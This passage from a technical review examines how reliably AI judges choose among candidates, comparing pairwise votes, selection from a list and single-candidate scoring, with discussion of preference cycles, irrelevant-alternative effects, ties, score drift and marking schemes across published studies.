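A mixture of several rankings fitted better than a single ranking in 19 of the 28 cases. In most cases, the mixture also matched or beat a single ranking at predicting pairs held out of the fit. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and cities.

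Multiple rankings may reflect factual confusion rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed confused about Denver, the 19th-largest US city, which it placed third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Even a single ranking can be uninformative, and Chawla and colleagues suspect this happened with models that knew nothing about half-lives.

The mixture also doesn't explain all the violations. Even in the nine cases where the fit used only one ranking, there were more violations than a single ranking predicts. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, for instance, the excess was 7.7 points.

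Near-copies provide another explanation, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge their model can't rule out. Suppose a generator returns C and a slightly blurrier version of it. A judge might prefer the sharp version to the blurry one 90% of the time, since nothing else differs, but prefer the blurry one to A 60% of the time and the sharp one to A 65% of the time. These preferences are sensible, but they break strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the sharp version to beat A at least 90% of the time. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Violations of this kind affect estimates of strength but don't stop a knockout from finding the best image.

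### Little evidence from images

No one seems to have published cycle rates for vision-language models that judge image quality, aesthetics or street scenes. The closest measurement is in *VidHal* (2024), which had models order three captions for a video through pairwise comparisons, then asked them to compare the first and last captions directly to see whether the answer contradicted the order. Even the weakest models were highly consistent. But judging which of two captions describes a video more accurately may be much easier than judging which of two good images is better.

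Some methods for judging images also hide cycles. *2AFC Prompting of Large Multimodal Models for Image Quality Assessment* (2024) has models compare images in both orders and drops inconsistent pairs before computing a ranking. If the verdict on D and C flips when their order is swapped, the method drops that pair, and the remaining votes put C above A and A above D without any visible conflict.

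Preferences about visual tasks can be intransitive. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) describes a cycle in preferences among Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on such tasks. That cycle concerns the models' overall performance, so it gives little evidence of how often a judge would contradict itself when comparing three images.

### What happens in a list

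List selection always returns one answer, so the developer never sees a cycle, but the underlying conflict remains. Suppose the judge with the cyclic preferences picks C from a list of C, A and D. If the developer removes A, the list becomes a comparison of C and D, and D wins. The choice changes even though C is still in the list. The same happens if the judge picks A and the developer removes D, or if it picks D and the developer removes C. For any judge whose pairwise preferences form a cycle, then, removing an option that lost can change which option it picks from a list.

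Such a judge lacks independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property built into Luce's rule that the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the list. A judge can lack this property without having cyclic preferences, because a weak third option may change which features of the other two get attention. People tend to favour an option more when the list also includes a clearly inferior version of it, which psychologists call the attraction effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that irrelevant candidates biased the hiring choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

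*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* reports the most careful measurements. It tests Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option when classifying text. The researchers gave Jev the right label and the strongest alternative, then added a third label and tried every order. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds between the other two by 0.20 to 0.23, excluding random variation between runs. A shift of 0.2 would turn a 60–40 split into 65–35.

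On questions from bank customers, adding an ordinary third label changed the top choice on 5% to 6% of items, and adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed it on 15%. Where both original labels had been plausible, the rates were 14% to 16% and 31%, respectively. Some of these changes were presumably random, since Jev can give different answers to the same question. Accuracy hardly changed, at 85.3% to 86.1% with three labels and 85.5% with two.

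The shift grew with the length of the list, from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated it, but lowered the accuracy of the final choice by 8.7 percentage points. Jev may be steadier than an ordinary language model. When the researchers listed the options in a prompt for Qwen3.5-4B-Base and measured the probability of each, adding one option shifted the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10.

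Bakshi and colleagues had four language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, choose from lists of three answers to a prompt. In some lists, two answers came from closely related models. In others, an answer from an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of those two. Related answers took votes mainly from each other. Compared with the unrelated replacement, a related answer raised the log-odds of the third answer over the other related one by 0.10, enough to turn an even split into 52.5–47.5. Under Luce's rule, the replacement would have left these odds unchanged.

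This result pools choices over 200 prompts. Related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which can shift the pooled odds even if every choice follows Luce's rule. Within prompts, the average shift was 0.03 and statistically unclear, although two of the four judges showed a clear shift of 0.12. The within-prompt average is the relevant figure for a developer choosing among several images for one user, and it suggests a small effect. But the answers were only as similar as related models' answers usually are, and two images from the same generator can be much more alike.

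No one seems to have measured this effect in vision-language models. In the closest study, *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) had models choose one product from a picture of a shelf with lettered labels. They varied the products, letters and positions separately and found that the letter A multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by up to 8.8. Their statistical model, like Luce's rule, gives each product a fixed strength, which rules out the effect by assumption.

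Biases this large would distort a simple before-and-after test with images, because adding image D changes the positions available to C and A and gives the judge another letter to favour. Replacing an image instead of adding one, as Bakshi and colleagues did with answers, avoids part of this problem. A developer could show C and A alongside D in every order, then alongside an unrelated image of similar quality, and compare the odds of the judge choosing C over A in the two cases.

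## Experiments that compare pairwise votes with selection from a list

Few experiments run both formats on the same candidates. In the ones below, the candidates are written answers to questions about an image, records of an AI agent's work on a computer, or plain text, but never images. Some experiments measure whole rankings rather than the choice of a winner, and a judge can be better at one than the other.

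### Pairs and full rankings

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for pairwise comparison in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They took images and questions from 14 datasets, including photos, charts and maths problems, and collected answers from six vision-language models. Model judges then scored single answers, compared two answers, or ranked a batch of answers, and six of the authors supplied the human verdicts. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, was the best judge. It agreed with people on 77.3% of pairs when ties were excluded and 63.6% when they were included. Its rankings had an average distance of 0.361 from the human ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that models judge pairs much as people do, but diverge significantly when they rank batches.

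The two figures don't support a direct comparison, because 0.361 is a normalised edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the sequence, so zero is a perfect match. People rank the four cat pictures C, A, B, D, and three quite different rankings are equally far from that order:

| Judge's ranking | Edit distance | Pairs in the right order | Best image first? |
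|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, D, B | 0.5 | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| A, C, B, D | 0.5 | 5 of 6 | No |
| A, B, D, C | 0.5 | 3 of 6 | No |

A developer who only wants the best image would be happy with the first ranking but not the other two. A random order has an average distance of 0.56 with three candidates and 0.66 with four, so GPT-4V's distance of 0.361 is clearly better than chance. But that distance can't be converted into a share of correct pairs or correct winners.

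Chen and colleagues also split the answers into three separate groups, one for each task, so no judge saw the same answers both in pairs and in a batch. GPT-4V still tended to do better at ranking batches on the datasets where it did better on pairs, with a correlation of −0.70 between its pair accuracy and its ranking distance across the 14 datasets. It did best in both formats on questions about AI-generated images, with 92.2% of pairs right and a distance of 0.070, and it was poor in both on science questions (64.7% and 0.462). Some sets of answers are apparently harder to judge in either format.

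Later judges show the same pattern on this benchmark. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested several small open models and trained two of them to penalise answers that contradict the image.

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs, without ties | Ranking distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, original test | 77.3% | 0.361 |
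| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, after training | 69.1% | 0.444 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 66.3% | 0.498 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B, after training | 64.5% | 0.505 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 62.3% | 0.517 |

The judges rank in the same order on both measures. Park and colleagues also list GPT-4V at 71.7% on pairs, a figure from a later test of the benchmark. Two measurements of the same judge in the same format can therefore differ by 5.6 points, more than any gap between formats in the selection experiments below.

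A training experiment by Park and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the two formats use the same ability. They took correct answers about images and made two worse versions of each, one with a wrong visual detail, such as a colour or a count, and one with both a wrong detail and faulty reasoning. They then trained Flex-Judge either to pick the better answer in a pair or to rank all three. Training on pairs raised its accuracy on pairs from 62.3% to 64.4%, and training only on rankings raised it to 64.8%. The ranking distance fell from 0.517 to 0.513 with pairs and to 0.500 with rankings. The differences between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that a judge needs to train on pairs to learn how to compare answers.

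Work on text judges allows a cleaner comparison, because the answers stay the same while the judge's prompt changes. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o ranked six or seven answers to a prompt, either directly or after giving a verdict on every pair (21 pairs for seven answers). The researchers checked the order of individual pairs against the labels. They also measured position bias as the correlation between two answers' positions in the judge's prompt and the verdict on them, where zero means no bias.

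| Output | Nectar: accuracy | RM-Bench: accuracy | MT-Bench: accuracy | Nectar: bias | RM-Bench: bias | MT-Bench: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise verdicts | 80.4% | 62.1% | 80.8% | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.033 |
| Ranking written after them | 82.2% | 62.4% | 83.7% | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| Direct ranking | 86.1% | 69.9% | 86.8% | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.056 |

Direct rankings were the most accurate on all three datasets, although they also had the most position bias and pairwise verdicts had the least. The bias was too weak to decide many verdicts, since even a correlation of 0.118 means that position accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Ties explain part of the accuracy gap, because pairwise verdicts could include ties, which earned half a point. But the ranking written after the verdicts had no ties and was still less accurate than the direct one, so ties can't explain the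 whole gap. The paper suggests that the intermediate verdicts act like written reasoning, which often lowered accuracy in its other tests.

Both versions show GPT-4o all the answers in a single call, so writing pairwise verdicts first isn't the same as judging each pair separately. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o also judged separate pairs, each in both orders. With a two-way choice, its accuracy was between 85.6% and 87.3%, depending on whether it reasoned first and how the two orders were combined, while direct ranking reached 86.8%. For six answers, judging separate pairs in both orders takes 30 calls and ranking takes one. The test used 1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. Its standard error was about one point, so it could have missed a small advantage for either format.

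The Nectar labels, by contrast, came from GPT-4o itself, which compared pairs in both orders. The 86.1% therefore measures how well one ranking call reproduces the verdicts of 42 pairwise calls to the same model. That is useful for saving money, but it isn't evidence that either set of verdicts is right.

### Choosing a single winner

Landesberg found a large gain from pairwise judging with two candidates, but limits that finding to two and calls for a separate test at the number of candidates a developer will use. Three studies have run such tests with both formats.

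Of these experiments, the one with the weakest judge slightly favours pairs. In *LOOKBACK*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small vision-language model from 2023, write five answers to each question about an image and then choose among them. For the list format, they used universal self-consistency. Ordinary self-consistency samples several answers and returns the most common one, which works for numbers but not for captions, since two captions rarely match word for word. In the universal version, the model is given all of its answers in one prompt and picks the one most consistent with the rest. For the pairwise format, the model ran a tournament of four comparisons.

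| Benchmark | Random choice | List | Pairs | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (short answers) | 62.57 | 63.78 | 64.90 | 84.07 |
| CHAIR (captions) | 70.20 | 71.07 | 70.58 | 84.17 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images and questions) | 44.84 | 43.09 | 44.67 | 80.71 |
| AMBER (descriptions) | 63.90 | 64.61 | 64.67 | 76.96 |
| Average | 60.38 | 60.64 | 61.21 | 81.48 |

VQAv2 and HallusionBench measure how often answers are correct. For CHAIR and AMBER, the score rises when a response mentions things that are in the image and falls when it mentions things that aren't.

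The pairwise tournament scored 0.57 points higher than list selection on average, but lower on captions. Neither procedure did much better than picking an answer at random. By Landesberg's recovery measure, the tournament achieved about 4% of the possible improvement over random choice, and list selection about 1%. On HallusionBench, both did worse than random choice.

The two methods also differed in more than format. With the list prompt, the model had to choose the most consistent answer, whereas a pairwise judge chooses the better of two. These criteria can conflict on HallusionBench, where LLaVA got the yes-or-no questions wrong more often than right. If each answer has a 45% chance of being right, the majority of five is right only 41% of the time, so a model that followed the list instruction perfectly would do worse than picking at random. Cho and colleagues also used the first answer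 whenever the list prompt produced no valid choice, and any such failures would have moved the list's score towards that of random selection. The tournament used four model calls, while the list used one. Cho and colleagues ran the list prompt three times, but they averaged the three accuracies instead of taking a majority vote across runs, so the repetition didn't improve the choice.

The result could also be due to luck in which answers were sampled. Cho and colleagues repeated the list test on VQAv2 with two new sets of answers. The list beat random choice by 1.2 points on the original set, the only one with a pairwise result, and by an average of 2.6 points on the two new sets. That 1.4-point difference is larger than the 1.1-point lead that pairwise votes had on this benchmark.

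Pairwise votes showed no advantage over selection from a list when the judge was much stronger. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Behavior Judge, which chooses among an AI agent's attempts at a task such as hiding certain rows in a spreadsheet. A model first describes what each of the agent's actions changed on the screen. The judge, GPT-5 in the main experiments, then reads these descriptions and the first and last screenshots, and picks an attempt.

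One experiment compared the two formats on OSWorld, a set of 361 desktop tasks on which a script checks whether an attempt succeeded. The list version used one call, and the pairwise version used the running-champion method.

| Attempts | Pairwise calls | Success with pairs | Success with a list | List's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 62.78% | 64.73% | 1.95 |
| 3 | 2 | 63.59% | 66.12% | 2.53 |
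| 4 | 3 | 63.68% | 68.04% | 4.36 |
| 5 | 4 | 66.00% | 66.86% | 0.86 |

The list scored higher every time, but this is weak evidence that the format helped. With two attempts (the first row), both formats show the same two candidates and ask the same question once, so the two-point gap, about seven of 361 tasks, must come from noise or some other difference between the prompts. The gaps with three and five attempts are about the same size or smaller. The gap with four attempts is larger, but that list score may have been high by chance, because a list of four GPT-5 attempts scored 66.5% elsewhere in the paper.

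The pairwise scores also look suspiciously low. The paper doesn't name the model that made the attempts in this comparison, but the figures fit GPT-5, whose single attempts succeeded 62.6% of the time. If GPT-5 made them, pairwise judging of two attempts did no better than choosing at random. Yet in the main experiment, with ten attempts per task, the same judge picked a successful one on 78.4% of the tasks where some had succeeded and others had failed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues chose the list because it is faster and uses fewer tokens, and they conclude only that the two formats perform similarly. The data support that conclusion better than they support the claim that lists perform better.

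Neither version corrected for order, which matters more for the running champion because it favours later attempts. The list version may also have been hurt by its prompt, which fills in the number of attempts but still tells the judge to evaluate "both sequences" and explain the differences between "the two", as if there were only two attempts. The experiment didn't test repeated votes, which would have been cheap, since judging ten attempts cost about 3 cents a task and producing a single attempt cost 72 cents.

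The third study tests a wider range of list lengths, but only on text. Toshniwal and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write 64 solutions to each of 256 competition maths problems and then choose among them in a knockout. They varied the group size from two, which is an ordinary pairwise knockout, to 16.

| Group size | Calls per knockout | Accuracy, one knockout | Accuracy, vote over eight knockouts |
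|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 21 | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 9 | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| 16 | 5 | 72.1% | 73.4% |

The largest difference in either column amounts to about one problem. A single solution was right 60.0% of the time, and at least one of the 64 solutions was right on 85.2% of problems, so the judge had plenty of room to do better or worse.

The table also allows a rough comparison at equal compute. Eight knockouts with groups of 16 take 40 calls and reach 73.4%, while one pairwise knockout takes 63 calls and reaches 72.1%. But the eight knockouts make the judge read 544 solutions instead of 126, so they are more efficient only if the judge's reasoning uses most of the compute, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length before every choice. The 1.3-point gain is also only about three problems.

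Choosing from 16 solutions can be harder than choosing from two and still give equally accurate results, because the judge has fewer chances to make a mistake. A solution has to survive six rounds in the pairwise knockout but only two with groups of 16. If only one solution were right, a judge that kept it 95% of the time in each pair would return it 74% of the time overall (0.95⁶). A judge that kept it only 86% of the time in each larger group would do equally well (0.86²).

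With a list of 16 solutions, this judge could also see which final answer was most common, because the prompt told it to start by grouping the solutions by answer. In a pair, it could see only whether two solutions agreed. The extra information is valuable in maths, where returning the most common answer was right on 68.4% of problems. It may have made up for any accuracy the judge lost by reading longer lists, but most image tasks don't offer it. If three of the four cat pictures show the cat awake, that doesn't make them a better match for a prompt that asks for a sleeping cat.

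### Judge strength, list length and candidate length

The studies' results differ slightly on which format is better, and their setups vary in the strength of the judge and the number and length of the candidates.

Judge strength is the explanation that best fits these results. The only judge that did better with pairs was LLaVA-1.5-7B, by far the weakest of those that chose a single winner in both formats. GPT-5 and QwQ-32B did at least as well with lists as with pairs, and so did GPT-4o on rankings. Lists could plausibly hurt weak judges more than strong ones, since small open models strongly favoured particular positions in tests by Vu and colleagues and by Xian and colleagues.

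Cho and colleagues also ran universal self-consistency with two newer models about the same size as LLaVA. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks and the recovery calculated from those averages.

| Judge | Random choice, 5 answers | List, 5 answers | Recovery, 5 answers | Recovery, 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.4 | 60.6 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.2 | 68.2 | 5% | 6% |
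| InternVL3-8B | 69.1 | 71.7 | 16% | 11% |

InternVL3-8B gained much more from the same list prompt than LLaVA did. Each model chose among its own answers, so the differences may come partly from the answers rather than the judging. Still, LLaVA's result seems a poor guide to how well current models select from a list. Cho and colleagues ran the tournament only with LLaVA, so the newer models might have gained from pairwise comparison too.

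Weak judges can also fail on pairs. On MT-Bench, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that Mistral-7B, a small text model, was 51.5% accurate when it voted once in each order of the two answers. Averaging its probabilities over the two orders, with the same written reasoning, raised accuracy to 73.5%. For a judge like this, the method of combining the orders matters far more than the gaps between formats measured so far. The paper tested lists only with GPT-4o, partly because the task is hard for smaller models, so it does not compare the two formats for a weak text judge.

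The number of candidates explains little, at least up to 16. On OSWorld, the list's lead over the pairwise version grew from two attempts to four and then shrank at five, whereas it should have shrunk steadily if longer lists were the problem. In the maths experiment, accuracy was flat from groups of two to groups of 16. Going from 5 to 25 answers in the table above reduced InternVL3's recovery but not Qwen's. These results don't contradict the finding by Lin and colleagues that accuracy falls as lists grow, because their lists ran to 160 options and they didn't compare them with a full set of pairwise votes.

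The effect of candidate length is harder to assess. LLaVA gained from pairwise comparison on the two benchmarks with short answers, lost on captions and neither gained nor lost on descriptions. If long candidates made lists difficult, it should have gained most on captions and descriptions. But the instruction to find the most consistent answer may have hurt list selection on HallusionBench in particular, so these results don't isolate the effect of length.

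The two studies with stronger judges avoided the problem by shortening the candidates. Toshniwal and colleagues gave the judge summaries of the solutions, after early tests found no significant benefit from the full reasoning. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues replaced most screenshots with written descriptions, and their results suggest that what the judge sees of each candidate can matter more than the format. With ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini, the success rate was 60.2% with the descriptions and 56.0% with only screenshots. The screenshot version had room for just 50 images, or five from each attempt, while a pairwise judge with the same limit could have seen 25 from each. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't test a pairwise judge with only screenshots, where pairwise comparison would have had its best chance of beating selection from a list.

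Image judges face the same trade-off when a developer pastes the candidates into one picture. If the picture has a fixed token budget, as in one test by Vu and colleagues, each image in a pair gets about twice as many tokens as each image in a list of four. Pairwise votes might then do better because the judge receives each image in more detail. A developer could get the same benefit from a list by sending the four images separately at full resolution.

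## What comparisons with single-candidate scoring add

Much of the evidence cited for pairwise judging comes from experiments that compared it with single-candidate scoring. Pairwise judging usually does better in these experiments, but multiple-choice selection also lets the judge compare candidates, so the results don't show that pairwise judging is better than multiple-choice selection.

### Why separate scores tie and drift

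Suppose a judge scores the cat pictures from 0 to 100, one picture per call. Judges tend to use round numbers, so if C (the matching image) deserves 84 by the judge's own standard and A (the cat that is awake) deserves 83, both may get 85, and the developer has to pick between them at random. If the developer instead asks the judge which image is better, a small difference is enough to decide the answer.

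The judge's standard can also drift between calls. A simple model of the score is

score of image i = q_i + c_i

where q_i is the quality the judge perceives and c_i is how lenient it happens to be in that call. The gap between the scores of C and A is then

(q_C − q_A) + (c_C − c_A)

Suppose image C is 4 points better than image A, and the judge's leniency varies from call to call with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each image is scored in a separate call, the difference in leniency between the two calls has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points. A then outscores C about 17% of the time, even though the judge's perception of the two images never changes. When both images, or all four, are in one prompt, the same leniency applies to each and cancels out.

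Single-candidate scoring also has advantages. Each candidate is scored alone, so the order of candidates in a prompt can't affect its score, and a single set of scores can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Images, edits and video

The broadest visual evidence comes from *GenArena*, which had four open models judge the same pairs both by scoring each candidate separately and by comparing the two directly. The table shows how often each model agreed with people, with scoring results before the arrow and comparison results after it.

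| Judge | Image generation, GenAI-Bench | Editing, GenAI-Bench | Editing, EditScore-Bench | Video, GenAI-Bench | Video, VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.1 → 60.5 | 73.4 → 83.9 | 58.3 → 83.7 | 62.0 → 73.3 | 57.0 → 61.5 |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 48.2 → 54.7 | 73.2 → 81.3 | 68.3 → 87.2 | 63.0 → 76.6 | – |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 50.7 → 61.9 | 66.4 → 83.1 | 53.4 → 75.0 | – | – |
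| UnifiedReward | 64.2 → 67.0 | 81.5 → 82.5 | 75.0 → 73.3 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 73.6 → 78.8 |

Direct comparison was more accurate than separate scoring in 16 of the 17 cases, with a median gain of 10.5 points. The exception was UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained as a judge, on EditScore-Bench. UnifiedReward generally gained less from comparison than models not trained as judges. On image generation and VideoGen-RewardBench, its separate scores were more accurate than the untrained Qwen's direct comparisons, so training a scorer can improve accuracy more than switching to comparison.

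Some of the gain may depend on how the test counts ties. Two of the judges scored below 50% on image generation, which is worse than chance and can happen when tied scores count as errors. For example, if a judge's scores tie on 30% of pairs and rank 80% of the rest correctly, its accuracy is 56% when ties count as errors and 71% when a coin toss settles them.

To measure drift, *GenArena* ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on identical inputs, converting each pair of single-candidate scores into a preference so that they could be compared with direct comparisons. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was higher with direct comparison on all four datasets. On GenAI-Bench, alpha was 0.73 with single-candidate scoring and 0.86 with direct comparison. On the other three, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.58 with scoring and from 0.66 to 0.71 with comparison.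 Alpha can't detect position bias, so the benchmark also needs its rule of judging each pair in both orders.

The paper's most striking result is less informative because it changes the judge as well as the format. The paper ranks seven image editors and compares the rankings with LMArena, a leaderboard built from people's votes. The rank correlation with LMArena was 0.86 for pairwise votes and 0.36 for scores. But the pairwise votes came from Qwen3-VL 8B, whereas the scores came from GPT-4.1 and were mostly copied from other papers. The claim that small open models beat GPT-5 has a similar problem, because GPT-5 only gave scores (75.5% on EditScore-Bench) and might also have done better with pairs.

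### How much of the gap comes from ties

Landesberg shows how common ties can be. GPT-5 scored four text answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Its scores tied on 67% of pairs, compared with 16% for the reference labels. In the separate test on 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied on 59.8%, while its direct comparisons tied on only 3.9%.

GPT-5 could declare a tie in the direct comparisons but rarely did, unlike the image judge that *GenArena* tested with a tie option.

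GPT-5 could detect differences between answers that the scores did not show. On 3,662 of the 7,000 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of these, against 50% expected by chance. With ties counted as half right, accuracy over the whole test rose from 60.5% with scoring to 80.6% with direct comparison, and the tied pairs account for roughly three quarters of that rise.

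A developer can also break ties by scoring each answer several times and averaging. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so the new winners were often no better than a random choice among the tied answers. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, achieved most of this gain, reaching 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

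The tie rate also varies by dataset. On three other datasets that Landesberg tested, scores tied on 19% to 37% of pairs. Results also depend on the judge. On a shared sample of about 500 prompts, scoring recovered 18.6% of the possible improvement with Llama-3.3-70B and 69.4% with GPT-5.2. That 50.8-point difference is larger than the 40-point gain from direct comparison on the 7,000 pairs.

With four candidates, the results conflict. Landesberg had pairwise votes for 3,741 of the prompts, covering an average of fewer than two of the six possible pairs per prompt. Counting the wins in these votes raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. The small tests that compared every pair favoured scoring instead. In one of them, GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% on 40 prompts, compared with 21.0% on the original 5,000. This large gap suggests that the tests differed in more than their format, and neither shows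 which method is better.

### The same verifiers, asked in two ways

A judge that compares candidates may also use different criteria from one that scores them. Guan and Du controlled for this by comparing their knockout with a scoring version that used the same five verifiers. The verifiers are small models that each check one aspect of an answer. In the scoring version, each verifier approved or rejected every answer, and the answer with the most approvals won. A third version kept the knockout but replaced the five aspects with five repeats of a general question about which solution was better.

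The table shows the results when GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each problem and GPT-5-mini judged them.

| Task | Yes/no, by aspect | Pairs, general question | Pairs, by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Completing a legal chess move | 62.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
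| Choosing a good chess move (advantage in pawns) | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

Judging pairs by aspect beat yes/no approval in these five cases and in all ten cases with answers from two other models. The gain was statistically significant in seven of the ten cases that Guan and Du tested.

However, yes/no approval is a coarse form of scoring. Five verifiers can produce only six different totals, so at least two of the eight answers must tie. The knockout also used more computation. Finer scores, or repeated approvals using as much computation as the knockout, might have narrowed the gap.

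The general pairwise question did worse than yes/no approval by aspect on every task in the table, and in nine of ten cases when Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers are included. On these tasks, clear criteria evidently helped more than pairwise comparison.

### Why two studies of proofs disagree

Mathematical proofs are a good test of scoring because experts can grade them, but a judge can't just check the final answer. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write eight proofs for each problem and then select one. It either labelled each proof correct or incorrect, scored each from 0 to 7, or compared them in a knockout or Swiss tournament. Human experts then decided whether the chosen proof was correct.

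Without selection, 26% of the proofs were correct. Scoring raised this to 36%, and the best tournament reached 47%. The Swiss tournament beat the knockout by only 3 points. Both scoring methods stopped improving after about five candidate proofs, while the tournaments kept improving up to eight. Coarse scores could explain this, because more proofs can tie for the top score when there are more candidates.

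*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) reports the opposite result with a scorer called ProofGrader. ProofGrader gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, has it score each proof from 0 to 7 five times, and takes the median. When ProofGrader chose among 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices. Its choices scored higher than those from a knockout or a full round robin judged by o3, whatever the number of proofs.

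The two studies used different judges and measures of success, but the marking scheme is the most likely reason for the reversal. Ma and colleagues tested the scheme's effect on a separate set of 435 proofs. On average, o3's scores differed from the experts' by 1.68 points with no extra material, 1.33 with a reference solution, 1.07 with a marking scheme and 0.96 with both. The reference solution alone seems to matter less. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave o4-mini a reference solution, its accuracy at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones rose only from 83.8% to 85.2%.

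A marking scheme also spreads the scores out. Without the extra material, o3 scored weak proofs about 1.7 points too high and scored strong proofs about 0.8 points lower than it did with the material. Scores that are closer together are more likely to tie or change order by chance. The scheme also gives the judge the same standard on every call, which is one benefit of seeing the candidates side by side.

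ProofGrader had another advantage, because the human experts also used marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme from the experts', its scores became less accurate. A fair test of the format would also give the tournament judges the scheme. If they compared proofs without it, the result mostly measures the value of the scheme.

Ma and colleagues say that pairwise selection takes much more computation than ProofGrader, but this is true only of the round robin. With 16 proofs, ProofGrader needs 80 calls, a round robin needs 120 and a knockout needs 15.

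An image prompt can have a marking scheme as well. For the cat pictures, a developer could award one point if the image contains a cat, one if the cat is black, one if it is in the basket, two if it is asleep and two if there is a red bicycle. C would get 7 points, A 5, B 3 and D none, so the scores would rank all four correctly without any comparison. Such a scheme works when the prompt lists what the image must contain, but it helps much less when two images both satisfy the prompt and the user wants the more beautiful one.

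### Choosing by score among several candidates

*Time to REFLECT* seems to show that choosing among several candidates is harder than judging a pair. The researchers copied records of research agents' work and planted one flaw in each copy, such as a fabricated citation. In the first test, a judge succeeded if it scored the original above one flawed copy. In the second, it had to score the original above all four to seven flawed copies. Accuracy was lower in the second test, and it fell more for records of the agents' working steps than for their final reports.

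Part of the drop comes from the lower chance level. If the scores were random and never tied, the original would score highest in half of the pairs, but in only 20% of groups with four flawed copies and 12.5% of groups with seven.

Correcting for chance doesn't remove the whole effect, because each extra copy is another flawed record that could score high by luck. Suppose a judge's scores have normally distributed errors, the copies are equally flawed, and the original outscores any one copy 80% of the time. The original then comes first in about 56% of groups with four copies and 45% of groups with seven. Kappa falls from 0.60 for pairs to 0.44 with four copies and 0.37 with seven, although the judge scores each record the same way.

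A developer who has to pick one candidate does face this difficulty. But the judge scores each record separately in both tests, so the fall can't come from confusion over a long list and isn't evidence against list selection. A list question about the same groups would show whether seeing all the records together helps or hurts.

Ties made both tests harder, because a tie counted as a failure. Qwen3-32B, which rated whole records on several dimensions, never scored the original higher in 140 pairs with a planted reasoning flaw. Random scores would sometimes have favored the original, so most of these pairs almost certainly tied. When the judges scored only the affected step, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose to 21.4%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. One changed step has little effect on the score of a long record, so a developer can detect some of the missed differences by having the judge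 score a smaller part.

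## Errors that extra votes do not remove

Swapping the image order cancels position bias, and extra votes cancel random errors, because both kinds of error sometimes favour one image and sometimes the other. Neither method cancels an error that favours the same image on every call.

Suppose a judge overrates image D, the blue bicycle with no cat, because of its vivid colours. When it compares D with C, the matching image, it chooses C only 40% of the time in either order. Because the judge favours the wrong image, adding votes makes the wrong result more likely. The majority of nine independent votes favours C 27% of the time, and the majority of 25 votes only 15%. In the earlier calculation, nine list questions raised the chance of selecting the best image to 89% only because that judge already favoured it.

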